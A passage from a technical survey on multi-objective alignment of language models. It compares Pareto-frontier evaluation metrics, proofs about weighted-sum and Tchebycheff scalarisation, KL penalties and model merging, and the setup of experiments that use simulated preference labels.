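Because the gap requires improvement on every objective, it can be 0 for a dominated answer. If the example had a further answer worth (1, −1), its gap would be 0 because nothing exceeds 1 on the first objective, even though (1, 0) dominates it. Like GD, the gap also does not measure coverage. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues average it over the policies that an imitation method learns, so a method that learned (1, 0) twice would have an average gap of 0.

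### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume can be computed without knowing the true frontier. The experimenter chooses a reference point z that is worse than the points of interest. With two objectives, each recovered point s defines a rectangle with z at its lower left corner and s at its upper right. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With more objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

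With the reference point at (0, 0), M's hypervolume is 0, because each of its points scores 0 on one objective and so its rectangles have no area. N's hypervolume is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Moving the reference point to (−2, −2) reverses the ranking, since M's hypervolume is then 8 and N's is 7.80.

N's compromise covers a square of area 0.2025 that M does not, wherever the reference point is. M reaches 0.1 further on each objective, which adds two strips that are 0.1 wide and grow longer as the reference point moves away. M therefore covers more area in total than N once the reference point is below about (−1.01, −1.01). Moving the reference point further away favours methods with good extremes over methods with good compromises.

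When the true frontier is known, the hypervolume ratio divides a method's hypervolume by the frontier's, so a perfect method scores 1. The frontier's hypervolume is 0.5 from (0, 0) and 8.5 from (−2, −2). Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−2, −2) raises M's ratio from 0 to 0.94 and N's from 0.41 to 0.92. The ratio makes scores easier to read, but M and N still swap ranks when the reference point moves, and a distant enough reference point brings any method's ratio close to 1.

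*MOCHA* (Madabushi, Janwani and Tucker, 2026), a method for designing robots together with their controllers, uses the origin as its reference point, which requires all rewards to be positive. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any compared method obtained on each objective and subtract 10% of the range. For M and N alone, this rule gives (−0.1, −0.1), and N leads by 0.39 to 0.21. Adding a useless method that returns only (−1, −1) moves the reference point to (−1.2, −1.2), and M then leads by 3.84 to 3.80. An experimenter can prevent this reversal by fixing the reference point before seeing any results.

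*APEX* (2026), a paper on training image generators with four rewards, measures hypervolume using the untrained base model's scores as the reference point. One model trained only to render legible text raised its text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its hypervolume was 0 because two of its other scores fell below the base model's, one of them only from 4.07 to 4.06. This reference point is reasonable if any regression is unacceptable, but a model that is slightly worse on one objective gets the same score as a model that is much worse on three.

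### Expected utility

Expected utility avoids the reference point, which Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) count in its favour in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that each user has a weight vector w and values a policy by the weighted sum of its rewards. If users can pick the best point in the recovered set, the metric is

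EU = average over w of max_{s in S} w·s.

With weights spread evenly between the two objectives, M scores 0.75 and N scores 0.675. The complete frontier also scores 0.75, so M gets a perfect score even though it offers no compromise. N's compromise adds nothing to its score because, as with C in the three-answer problem, one of the two extremes always does at least as well on a weighted sum. Branke (2023) notes this general limitation in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, where only points on the convex hull (the outer boundary of all mixtures) contribute to the score when utilities are linear.

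Other utility functions can reverse the result. For a user who cares only about the lower of the two scores, M is worth 0, N is worth 0.45 and the complete frontier is worth 0.5.

M deserves its perfect score only if it is acceptable to choose between its two models at random for each request.

### Sparsity and spacing

Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring points are, and lower scores count as better. *BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025), a benchmark for controlling heating and cooling in buildings, calculates it by sorting the recovered values on each objective separately, squaring the gaps between neighbours, summing the squares over all objectives and dividing by |S| − 1. M scores 2 and N scores 0.405.

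A low sparsity score can simply mean that all the points lie close together. Three evenly spaced points on the true frontier, at its two ends and midpoint, score 0.5, which is worse than N's score because N covers a shorter stretch. Suppose a third method has collapsed and returns only (0.31, 0.29), (0.30, 0.30) and (0.29, 0.31). These points are far from the frontier and nearly identical, but their sparsity of 0.0002 is by far the best in the example.

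Madabushi and colleagues use a related measure called spacing, the standard deviation of the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour. M, N and the collapsed method all have a spacing of 0, the best possible score, because the points in each set are equally far apart. Madabushi and colleagues also report hypervolume, which would reveal the collapse. Sparsity and spacing are informative only when the sets being compared extend about equally far.

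### Whether a model obeys the requested weights

The metrics above don't account for which request produced which point, a serious omission for a preference-conditioned model. Suppose one such model produces N's three points in the right order, giving (0.9, 0) when asked to put all the weight on the first objective, (0.45, 0.45) for even weights and (0, 0.9) for all the weight on the second. A model that produces the same points with the two extremes swapped has the same GD, IGD and hypervolume.

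Lee and colleagues use three measures to tell such models apart. For each requested w, they compute the weighted return w·J(w), where J(w) is the reward vector the model achieves for that request. The inner product is the average of these returns, the minimum scalarised return is the lowest of them, and the preference gap is the highest minus the lowest. The table shows all three measures for four imaginary models given the same three requests.

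| Model | Inner product | Minimum scalarised return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect: (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N's points in the right order | 0.750 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| N's points with the extremes swapped | 0.150 | 0 | 0.45 |
| always (0.45, 0.45) | 0.450 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the table, the model that ignores the request has the smallest preference gap and the perfect model has the largest, although a small gap is meant to indicate a good model. The perfect model has a gap because, on this frontier, even it earns a lower weighted return for balanced requests than for extreme ones. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can achieve a small gap by ignoring the request, and they read the gap alongside the minimum return and the frontier itself. Of the measures in the table, only the inner product exposes the model that ignores the request; the minimum return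 does not.

Bonin and colleagues define expected utility with the same inner product, but use the policy that the model produces for w instead of the best policy in the set. The difference between the two values is the utility lost when the model doesn't produce the best policy for w. For the swapped model, the best available point gives an average of 0.75 over the three requests, while the point the model produces gives 0.15.

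They also propose two measures of coverage. One of them, effective coverage, is exp(−Σ_k ρ_k ln ρ_k), where ρ_k is the share of all weightings for which point k is the best in the set. It gives the effective number of points in use. M, N and the collapsed method all score 2, because in each set the two extreme points are each best for half of the weightings.

The other measure, abandoned preference mass, accounts for quality. It is the share of weightings for which a method's best weighted return is less than 90% of a baseline's. With the true frontier as the baseline, the collapsed method abandons every weighting. N abandons none because its return is exactly 90% of the frontier's throughout, but it would abandon all of them if its return were slightly lower throughout. In Bonin and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, this measure tracked the harm from a training technique more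 closely than effective coverage did, with a correlation of −0.73 compared with 0.40 for effective coverage. They point out that it uses the same recovered frontiers as expected utility, so it is another description of the harm and not independent evidence of it.

### Which metrics always favour a dominating set

One set dominates another if, for every point in the second, the first contains a point at least as good on all objectives, and the reverse doesn't hold. Branke calls a metric Pareto compliant if the dominating set always scores strictly better. Under a weakly compliant metric, the dominating set may tie but never scores worse.

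| Metric | Needs the true frontier | M | N | Pareto compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generational distance | yes | 0 | 0.071 | no |
| IGD, three-point sample | yes | 0.236 | 0.090 | no |
| IGD+, three-point sample | yes | 0.167 | 0.090 | weakly |
| Additive epsilon, whole line | yes | 0.5 | 0.275 | weakly |
| Average linear-program gap | yes | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0.2025 | weakly |
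| Hypervolume from (−2, −2) | no | 8 | 7.80 | yes |
| Hypervolume ratio from (−2, −2) | yes | 0.94 | 0.92 | yes |
| Expected utility, best point in set | no | 0.75 | 0.675 | weakly |
| Sparsity | no | 2 | 0.405 | no |

GD and the average linear-program gap can get worse when a method finds another useful point, because both are averages over the recovered points. A method that returns only (1, 0) has a GD of 0. If it also finds (0.45, 0.45), users gain an option and lose nothing, but its GD rises to 0.035.

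Hypervolume is fully compliant only if every point beats the reference point on all objectives. With the reference point at (0, 0), the points (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) both score 0, although the first dominates the second. IGD+ is only weakly compliant, as *pymoo* and RDocumentation describe it, although Branke lists it as compliant. For example, when IGD+ is measured against the three-point sample, the two ends and the midpoint already score 0. Adding (0.75, 0.25), which is also on the true frontier, improves the set without changing its score.

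Pareto compliance determines how a metric ranks two sets only when one set dominates the other. Neither M nor N dominates the other, so even a fully compliant metric like hypervolume can rank either one higher, depending on the reference point.

### The scale of the rewards

Straight-line distances treat a unit of one reward as equal to a unit of another. If the experimenter multiplies the second reward by 10, N's shortfall at one end of the frontier is still 0.1, but its shortfall at the other end becomes 1. Its IGD rises from 0.090 to 0.534, and nearly all of that comes from the second objective. Dividing each reward by its range on the true frontier, as the linear program does, removes this effect.

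Multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies all hypervolumes by the same constant, as long as the reference point is rescaled too. *APEX*, for example, divides one reward by 26 and another by 10, which changes the size of the hypervolumes but not their order. If both rewards grow tenfold but the reference point stays at (−2, −2), N beats M by 60.25 to 44, the opposite of the earlier result. A nonlinear transformation, such as converting rewards to win probabilities, can change the order even if it is also applied to the reference point.

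The scale of the rewards also changes what the weights mean in expected utility. Multiplying the second reward by 10 makes the end of the frontier that favours the second objective the best choice for 91% of weightings, up from 50%. A metric that averages evenly over weights then mostly measures the second objective.

### How noise inflates a recovered frontier

The examples so far assume that each policy's average rewards are known exactly, but experimenters usually estimate them from a limited number of sampled responses. Some policies therefore look better than they are by chance, and keeping only the policies with undominated estimates tends to select these overestimated ones.

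Suppose ten models all have true average rewards of (0.45, 0.45), and each estimated average has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Scoring 100 responses per model would give errors of this size if individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. Each model's true rewards sum to 0.9, but the highest of the ten estimated sums is 1.01 on average. The sum on the true frontier is 1, so the best-looking model typically appears to lie beyond what any policy can achieve. With 10,000 responses per model, the highest sum averages 0.91. With 100 responses per model but 100 models, it averages 1.08. Noise therefore inflates the best result more for a method that trains or samples more policies.

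Branke shows the effect on standard metrics using a fixed set of solutions and a known frontier. Random errors of up to η distort each solution's observed values, and lower scores are better. As η rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the IGD+ of the observed values improved from 6.42 to 4.23, although the solutions had not changed. The R2 metric, which averages the best available utility over a sample of utility functions, improved from 12.75 to 7.06.

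Scoring solutions by their true values removes this illusion, and many papers do so when those values are available. Branke argues that this still misses some of the harm from noise, because a user has to choose from the estimates and may choose badly even if the set contains every truly undominated solution. Branke's alternative metrics simulate this choice. For each target point or utility function, they select the solution with the best estimated score and then score its true value. Under the same increase in noise, the modified IGD+ worsened from 6.44 to 8.32 and the modified R2 from 12.96 to 13.41.

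On a test problem with a short list of responses, the experimenter can compute each policy's true averages and use either approach. On a language task, the closest substitute is to select the undominated models on one set of responses and score them on a new set, which removes most of the bias. Noise can also contaminate a pooled reference set, because a single lucky estimate becomes a target for every method. When the true frontier is known, a hypervolume ratio above 1 indicates that either the estimates are noisy or the frontier is wrong.

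### What a sound report contains

A sound report gives at least one metric for distance, such as GD or the linear-program gap, and one for coverage, such as IGD+ or additive epsilon. It also states which sample of frontier points it used. The frontier should have the same policy class and KL penalty as the method. For a preference-conditioned model, the report also needs a measure, such as the inner product, that relates each result to the requested preference. If the report includes hypervolume, it should state the reference point and how the rewards were scaled.

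The scores should come from the true rewards, even if the method learned from something else. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents learn reward models from simulated teachers' preferences and are evaluated on the original rewards, which they never receive. Methods should also return similar numbers of points. *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2022) lists population size, the stopping rule and the choice of metric among the settings that make fair comparison difficult.

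Training is random too, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and compute the metrics separately for each run. Pooling the points from all runs into one frontier would bring back the best-of-many problem. *APEX* reports single runs, which cannot show how much of a difference is due to chance. Lee and colleagues use five seeds. On their summarisation task, the two highest mean hypervolumes were 1.478 and 1.470. The first had a standard deviation of 0.111, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.34 to 1.62, so the difference is far too small to rank the two methods.

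The report should also state what its error bars represent. Lee and colleagues give standard deviations, while Adikari and colleagues give standard errors. For any given set of five results, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation.

Averaging a metric over runs does not show where on the frontier the runs differ. *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996) defines a typical result by analogy with the median. A run reaches a reward vector if it finds a policy at least as good on every objective. The method's typical frontier is the boundary of the region that at least half the runs reach. Drawing the same boundary for a quarter and three-quarters of the runs shows which trade-offs the method finds reliably.

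## What mathematical proofs say each method can reach

Alignment papers give two different answers to whether linear scalarisation can find a whole frontier, and both are correct because they concern different classes of policies. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably miss non-convex parts of the frontier, so they change the weights during training. Qiu and colleagues prove that sweeping the weights finds every weakly Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise.

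### The same picture, read in two directions

With two objectives, all reward vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outward as far as possible while it still touches at least one reachable reward vector.

Lu and colleagues argue that the last contact always falls on the convex hull. Suppose a reward vector lies below the line joining two others, as C does in the three-answer problem with fixed answers. Some point on that line dominates the vector, so its weighted sum is at least as high. That sum is an average of the sums at the two ends, so at least one end scores at least as high as the vector. For C, one end always scores strictly higher, so no choice of weights selects C.

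Conversely, if the reachable set is convex, every weakly optimal reward vector v maximises some weighted sum of the two objectives. No policy beats v on both objectives, so the reachable set stays outside the open quadrant above and to the right of v. Because both sets are convex, a straight line through v separates them. This line cannot slope upward, or it would cut into the quadrant, so it corresponds to weights that are zero or positive, and v maximises that weighted sum. Randomising makes the reachable set convex, since a biased coin flip between two policies can reach any point on the line segment between their reward vectors.

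Qiu and colleagues also prove that strictly positive weights yield exactly the Pareto-optimal policies, excluding those that are only weakly optimal. This result depends on the reachable set having flat faces and finitely many corners. On Set A, whose frontier is a smooth curve, the endpoints y = 0 and y = 1/4 are Pareto optimal, but reaching them requires giving one objective zero weight.

### Which assumptions fit a language model

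For fixed-answer policies, Qiu and colleagues prove only that positive weights never produce a dominated policy. They agree with Lu and colleagues that the weights may miss some optimal policies. Some uses need fixed answers, as in the earlier medical example, but a language model that samples its responses already follows a randomised policy.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies tasks with finitely many situations and actions, where each objective is a long-run average cost. The corners of the reachable set are again fixed-action policies, and Luo and Pappas prove that neighbouring corners differ in only one situation, so a policy can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that situation alone. They also give the probability it should use, which depends on how often the situation comes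 up under each policy. For example, if it comes up half the time under the first policy and a quarter of the time under the second, a mixed policy should follow the first with probability 2/3, not 1/2, to land midway between their reward vectors. In a one-step task, the policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so the probability is 1/2.

The coverage theorem also assumes that every policy is available, but a network of limited size can express only some policies. Suppose a response has two sentences, each of which either explains or refuses. Two explanations earn rewards of (1, 0), two refusals earn (0, 1), and an incoherent mixture earns (0, 0). If a network chooses each sentence independently and explains with probability p, its average rewards are (p², (1 − p)²). This curve bows inward, so maximising a weighted sum yields only the extreme settings, p = 0 and p = 1, even though the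 network can randomise. At p = 0.5 the network averages (0.25, 0.25), while a coin flip between the two extreme networks averages (0.5, 0.5).

Real language models choose each token in light of the earlier ones, so they can avoid this particular failure. Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is still critical for them, because random responses make rewards a highly nonlinear function of the parameters. But nonlinearity alone does not necessarily bend the frontier. For example, a network that gives answer A with probability σ(θ) and answer B otherwise has rewards that are nonlinear in its parameter θ, but its reward vectors (σ(θ), 1 − σ(θ)) form a straight line. Whether the frontier bends depends on the shape of the set of reward vectors the network can reach, which nobody has computed for a large model.

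The coverage theorem also assumes that users care about average rewards. Suppose a user instead values each response by adding the square roots of its two rewards. A and B are then worth 1 each, so a coin flip between them is worth 1 on average. C, the guarded answer, is worth 1.265 and is now the best choice, although the coin flip dominates it on average rewards. If the user applies the square roots to the average rewards, the coin flip is worth 1.414, more than C. For criteria applied to averages, Luo and Pappas prove that the best policy always lies on the frontier of average rewards, provided the criterion improves whenever any objective does. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K fixed-action policies is enough.

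Agnihotri and colleagues object that methods such as MODPO and Rewarded Soups cannot describe the whole frontier, because each learns from a single combined reward. A single training run does give only one point, but the objection does not apply to a sweep over many weightings. On Set A, every point between the two ends is the unique optimum for some weighting.

### Flat stretches and the KL penalty

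The coverage theorem covers every policy that maximises a weighted sum, including those that tie, but a training run returns only one of them. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). If policies may randomise, the frontier is the straight line between these points. The best policy always takes the second action when the first objective has more than half the weight, and the first action when it has less than half. With equal weights, every policy scores 0.5. The solver may return any of them, and the user cannot choose which.

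With finitely many prompts and responses, the whole frontier consists of flat stretches like this. Apart from ties, weights return only its corners.

A KL penalty removes the ties, as it did in the two-prompt problem. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which each weighting has exactly one optimum, that optimum is Pareto optimal, and every Pareto-optimal point is the optimum for some weighting. It shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty meets these conditions if the policy can visit every state and the experimenter considers all policies, not just those that a given network can express.

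With a uniform reference policy and a penalty of τ = 0.1, the optimal policy in the two-action example takes the second action with probability σ(6(2w − 1)), where w is the weight on the first objective. Weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give average first rewards of 0.500, 0.661 and 0.750, all strictly inside the flat stretch.

Jiang and colleagues' result concerns penalised objectives, meaning each average reward minus the KL penalty, and the frontier for these objectives has a different shape. In the example, the penalised optimum for w = 1 scores (0.731, 0.134) and the one for w = 0 scores (0.134, 0.731). The even mixture incurs no penalty and stays at (0.5, 0.5), well outside the line between them. The straight frontier has become an outward curve, so varying the weights can now reach all of it. As the earlier examples with three answers and two prompts showed, points on this frontier can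 still fall short of the best unpenalised rewards.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Another way to reach the inside of a flat stretch, or an inward one, is to change the formula that combines the objectives. Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result:

max_i λ_i (V_i* + ι − V_i).

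Here V_i is the policy's average reward on objective i, V_i* is the highest average any policy achieves on it, and ι is a small positive constant.

In the three-answer problem with fixed answers, the best score on each objective is 1. With equal weights and ι ignored, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B and 0.3 for C, so C wins. C also wins for any other λ₁ between 0.375 and 0.625. In the two-action example with randomising, the optimal policy takes the second action with probability λ₁, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points along the flat stretch.

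Qiu and colleagues prove that sweeping all positive weights finds exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, whether or not policies may randomise. If the solution for a given weighting is unique, it is Pareto optimal, but if several solutions tie, a solver may return a dominated one. In their earlier five-action example, the actions worth (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2) are equally good on the first objective. With ι = 0.01 and λ₁ above about 0.981, the weighted shortfall on the first objective is larger than that on the second for both actions, so they tie and a solver may return (0.8, 0.2). Qiu and colleagues also prove that some set of weightings always avoids this problem and still covers every Pareto-optimal reward vector, though a user would not know in advance which weightings these are. A smoothed version, which replaces the maximum with a differentiable approximation, makes it possible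 to use the weights to distinguish Pareto-optimal policies from those that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

The guarantee assumes exact minimisation, which is harder here than for a weighted sum. The maximum has kinks, which hamper gradient methods. It also applies to averages, so it does not split into a separate reward for each response. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem as a game between the policy, a set of adjustable weights and one auxiliary policy per objective. Their algorithm reaches an error of ε with a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε². The algorithm works only for policies that may randomise. They leave open the question of an efficient algorithm for fixed-answer policies, for which linear weights fail most clearly.

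### Thresholds as another label for weights

For the problem Agnihotri and colleagues solve, constrained optimisation reaches the same policies as a weighted sum, although they present it as an alternative to combining the objectives into one reward.

Call the objective to be maximised F and the constrained one G, and let v(b) be the highest F that any policy can achieve while keeping G at or above the threshold b. In a concave problem, a mixture of two policies does at least as well on F and G as the same mixture of their scores. The function v is then concave, so its graph has a line touching it at b with the whole graph on or below it. If the slope of this line is −λ, every policy satisfies

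F + λG ≤ v(b) + λb.

The constrained optimum attains this bound, so it also maximises F + λG. Dividing F + λG by 1 + λ gives a weighted sum with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). The only further condition is that some policy strictly exceeds the threshold. λ is the exchange rate between the objectives at that point on the frontier. On Set A, for example, requiring an average r₂ of at least −0.482 makes y = 0.149 optimal with λ = 1, and y = 0.149 is also the optimum for equal weights.

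Agnihotri and colleagues derive the same connection for their method. For a given λ, their best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the weighted sum of win probabilities. If a constraint fails, its multiplier rises, so training puts more weight on that objective.

Without a penalty, thresholds do have an advantage over weights on a flat stretch of the frontier, because they can select a single point there. In the two-action example, requiring at least 0.4 on the second objective selects the mixture worth (0.6, 0.4). The corresponding multiplier is 1, which weights the objectives equally, so all mixtures tie and the weights can't select one.

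The equivalence fails if policies must give fixed answers, because the problem is then no longer concave. With a threshold of 0.3 on harmlessness in the three-answer problem, the best fixed answer is C, with a helpfulness of 0.4. Replacing the constraint with a multiplier λ gives A a score of 1 − 0.3λ, B a score of 0.7λ and C a score of 0.4 + 0.1λ. The maximum of these scores is lowest at λ = 1, where A and B both score 0.7 and C scores 0.5. A policy allowed to randomise between A and B could reach that helpfulness of 0.7 and still meet the threshold. With fixed answers, an algorithm that adjusts the multiplier will therefore alternate between A and B without settling on C, whereas a direct search among answers that meet the threshold finds C.

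In Agnihotri and colleagues' method, the weights that correspond to the thresholds apply to win probabilities, not rewards. They argue that the win-probability and reward versions of the problem are equivalent, but their proof assumes that reward differences have the same symmetrical spread for every policy. On Set B at x = 0, a policy that flips a coin between y = 0 and y = 1 has an average r₁ of 0.5, as does a policy that always answers y = 0.707. Against an opponent that always answers y = 0, the coin flip wins 61.6% of comparisons on r₁ and the fixed answer wins 62.2%. A threshold between these figures would accept one policy and reject the other.

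### When trained models combine exactly

Methods that reuse one model per objective have a harder task, because they must build the optimum for a new weighting without training on it. Shi and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle. Their proof assumes that each model π_i is the exact penalised optimum for its own reward r_i, with the same reference policy and the same β, so that it follows the exponential formula given earlier. Each π_i is raised to the power of its weight w_i, and the results are multiplied. Because the weights add up to 1, the reference probabilities combine into a single factor ref(y|x), and the exponents add up to w·r/β. Once rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, the product is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted reward.

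In the three-answer problem with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the helpfulness model gives A 99.75% of the time and the harmlessness model gives B 99.75% of the time. Combining them with equal weights gives A and B 42% each and C 16%, matching the exact optimum computed earlier. Averaging the two models' probabilities instead would give C only 0.25%.

The KL penalty makes it possible to find a good compromise by combining single-objective models. Shi and colleagues consider two specialised responses, which score (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on two objectives, and two others, which score (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Without a penalty, each model always gives its own specialised response. Neither model's output shows which of the other two responses is better, so no way of combining the models can find it reliably. With a KL penalty, both models give the better compromise a slightly higher probability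 than the worse one, and multiplying their probabilities amplifies this difference. The same result rules out any guarantee for merging models trained without such a penalty.

If the models share a reference policy and have different values of β, the product is still optimal, but for weights other than those requested, because a model with half the β counts twice as much.

The theorem concerns whole responses, but the practical method combines probabilities one token at a time. Suppose two models both begin a response with token L 60% of the time and token R 40% of the time. After L, one model produces a particular ending 99% of the time, and the other produces a different ending 99% of the time. After R, they agree. The token-by-token method picks L because it has the higher combined probability at the first step. The exact combination over whole responses starts with R 77% of the time,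 because every response that begins with L is very unlikely under one of the two models. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance.

They also bound the effect of imperfect training. If every response's log-probability under each trained model is within L of its exact value, and the divergence from the reference policy to each trained or exact model is at most C, the combined policy's penalised score falls short by at most 2βe^C × L. This bound applies to the product over whole responses, not to the token-by-token shortcut, and is informative only when the models stay close to the reference. In the three-answer problem with L = 0.1, it allows a shortfall of 0.22 when β = 1 and 1.38 when β = 0.1. The second figure is larger than the range of the rewards.

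### A merged model that cannot match the optimum

Shi and colleagues show that weight merging, which averages parameters instead of multiplying probabilities, has no comparable guarantee. Their counterexample, reproduced by Agnihotri and colleagues, is the small problem described earlier, with a uniform reference policy, a penalty of 1 and three responses that each earn 1 on their own objective.

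The network has two layers. In the model for objective i, the first layer sends a signal of 1 to hidden unit i, and the second layer passes that signal to response i with a strength of 1. Response i therefore gets a score of 1, and the others get 0. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score, and the result is the exact optimum for that objective.

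Merging the three models with coefficients a, b and c that add up to 1 scales both the signal to the first hidden unit and the strength of the connection from that unit by a. The first response therefore scores a², and the merged scores are (a², b², c²).

For weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal scores must differ by steps of 1/3. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores can be any (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3). Matching them would require

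a + b + c = √t + √(t + 1/3) + √(t + 2/3).

Since a² cannot be negative, t is at least 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0.577 + 0.816 = 1.393. The coefficients add up to 1, so no merge gives the optimal policy.

The proof does not show how much this lowers the score. Here the exact optimum has a penalised score of 0.370 and the reference policy scores 0.333. Merging with the requested weights as coefficients scores 0.365, which captures about 87% of the possible gain over the reference policy. The best possible coefficients capture about 88%.

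All the merged models in this example lie on the penalised frontier, so the result does not prove that such baselines are not Pareto optimal, although Agnihotri and colleagues present it as doing so. For instance, merging with coefficients 0, 1/3 and 2/3 gives scores of 0, 1/9 and 4/9. Adding 4/27 to each gives 4/27, 7/27 and 16/27, which add up to 1, so the merged model is the exact optimum for weights of about 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59. The same calculation works for every other merge in the example. Merging does fail on coverage and control, because a user who gives the first objective no weight still gets the model that is optimal when that objective has a weight of about 15%. The theorem does not apply to MODPO and Rewards-in-Context, which Agnihotri and colleagues also count among the merging methods, because neither averages parameters.

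The squares come from averaging two layers that multiply each other. Shi and colleagues note that if the models differ only in a final linear layer, merging averages the response scores and matches the exact combination. Attention layers can cause worse problems than the squares. They multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Averaging the reversed model with the original cancels out the queries and keys, so two models that behave identically can merge into one that doesn't work. Rame and colleagues recommend starting from the same pre-trained model, which makes such a reversal unlikely but doesn't remove the squares.

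### Spacing the points along the frontier

Even if weights can reach every point on the frontier, evenly spaced weights may put most of the points in one part of it. On Set A, a weight of 0.1 on r₁ achieves most of the available gain, and weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give y values of about 0.059, 0.149 and 0.227.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a point that moves along the frontier at an uneven speed as the weight w goes from 0 to 1. The speed is the length of the change in the reward vector per unit change in w. Integrating the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled, and dividing that distance by the total length gives a function Φ(w) that goes from 0 to 1. To get N + 1 evenly spaced points, their first rule picks the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

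On Set A, the frontier is about 0.285 long. A weight of 0.1 gives a point 65% of the way along it, and a weight of 0.5 gives a point 85% of the way along. Five evenly spaced points need weights that are hard to guess: about 0, 0.002, 0.03, 0.23 and 1.

For a one-step problem with a KL penalty, the speed has an exact formula:

speed = (1/β) × √((1 − w)² + w²) × Var(r₁ − r₂),

where the variance is taken over the responses of the optimal policy for w. The point moves fastest when the policy divides its probability between responses that favour different objectives. In the two-action example with a penalty of 0.1, it moves 24 times as fast at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.9. When the rewards are unknown, Jiang and colleagues estimate them from samples and insert the estimates into the formula. They prove that the error in Φ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, and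 100 simulated trials agreed with this.

Most problems have no such formula, so the SURF algorithm estimates Φ while it trains:

1. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains one model for each, for a limited number of steps.
2. It measures the straight-line distances between neighbouring reward vectors and adds them up to estimate Φ.
3. It moves part of the way from its old estimate of Φ to the new one, chooses new weights, and continues training each model from where it stopped.

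For two objectives, Jiang and colleagues prove that the combined error in Φ and in the trained models shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a floor proportional to 1/N², which remains because a finite number of points can only approximate a curve. The proof requires the speed to be finite and nonzero everywhere. Set A without a penalty violates this condition because the speed becomes infinite as w approaches 0. A flat stretch without a penalty also violates it because the point jumps from one end to the other, and no choice of weights can reach the points in between.

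Jiang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three reinforcement-learning tasks and one language-model task. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The trade-off is between fishing and collecting wood in Fishwood, and between speed and effort in the mountain-car task. For the language-model task, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness. In the table, the variation in gaps is the standard deviation of the distances between neighbouring points divided by the mean distance, so 0 means even spacing.

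| Task | Metric | Even weights | Weight merging | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | variation in gaps | 1.091 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | IGD | 0.0451 | 0.0068 | 0.0021 |
| Fishwood | variation in gaps | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.026 |
| Fishwood | IGD | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.0090 |
| Mountain car | variation in gaps | 0.725 | 1.232 | 0.441 |
| Mountain car | IGD | 6.41 | 9.45 | 6.00 |
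| Reddit summaries | variation in gaps | 0.65 | 1.69 | 0.30 |
| Reddit summaries | hypervolume | 3.76 | 0.75 | 4.03 |

With the same training budget, SURF spaced its points more evenly than even weights did on all four tasks. On Deep Sea Treasure, merging produced the most even spacing, but its points lay off the frontier, so its IGD was higher. On Fishwood, where even weights already covered the frontier well, better spacing brought little other benefit. The difference between the mountain-car IGD scores of 6.41 and 6.00 could easily be chance, since their standard deviations over eight runs were 0.88 and 0.72.

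The language-model result is harder to interpret. Its error bars come from ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the models were retrained. Jiang and colleagues lacked the resources to compute a dense reference frontier for this task and report no IGD. The six trade-offs were more evenly spread, according to the spacing scores, but their distance from the best achievable summaries is unknown.

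## Experiments on preference data made from known rewards

Most of the proofs assume exact optimisation and known rewards, but alignment methods usually have to learn from comparisons. An experimenter who has chosen the rewards can simulate the annotators with a program that labels the comparisons, train a method on the labels alone, and then score the resulting policy with the true rewards. Agnihotri and colleagues ran such a study on Sets A and B and concluded that existing methods consistently fail to reach the frontier.

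### Four datasets from two rewards

They drew a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They then labelled the preferred response with the Bradley-Terry model, making four datasets:

- The r₁ dataset has labels based on r₁ alone.
- The r₂ dataset has labels based on r₂ alone.
- The joint dataset draws one label from each reward and keeps the comparison only if the two labels agree.
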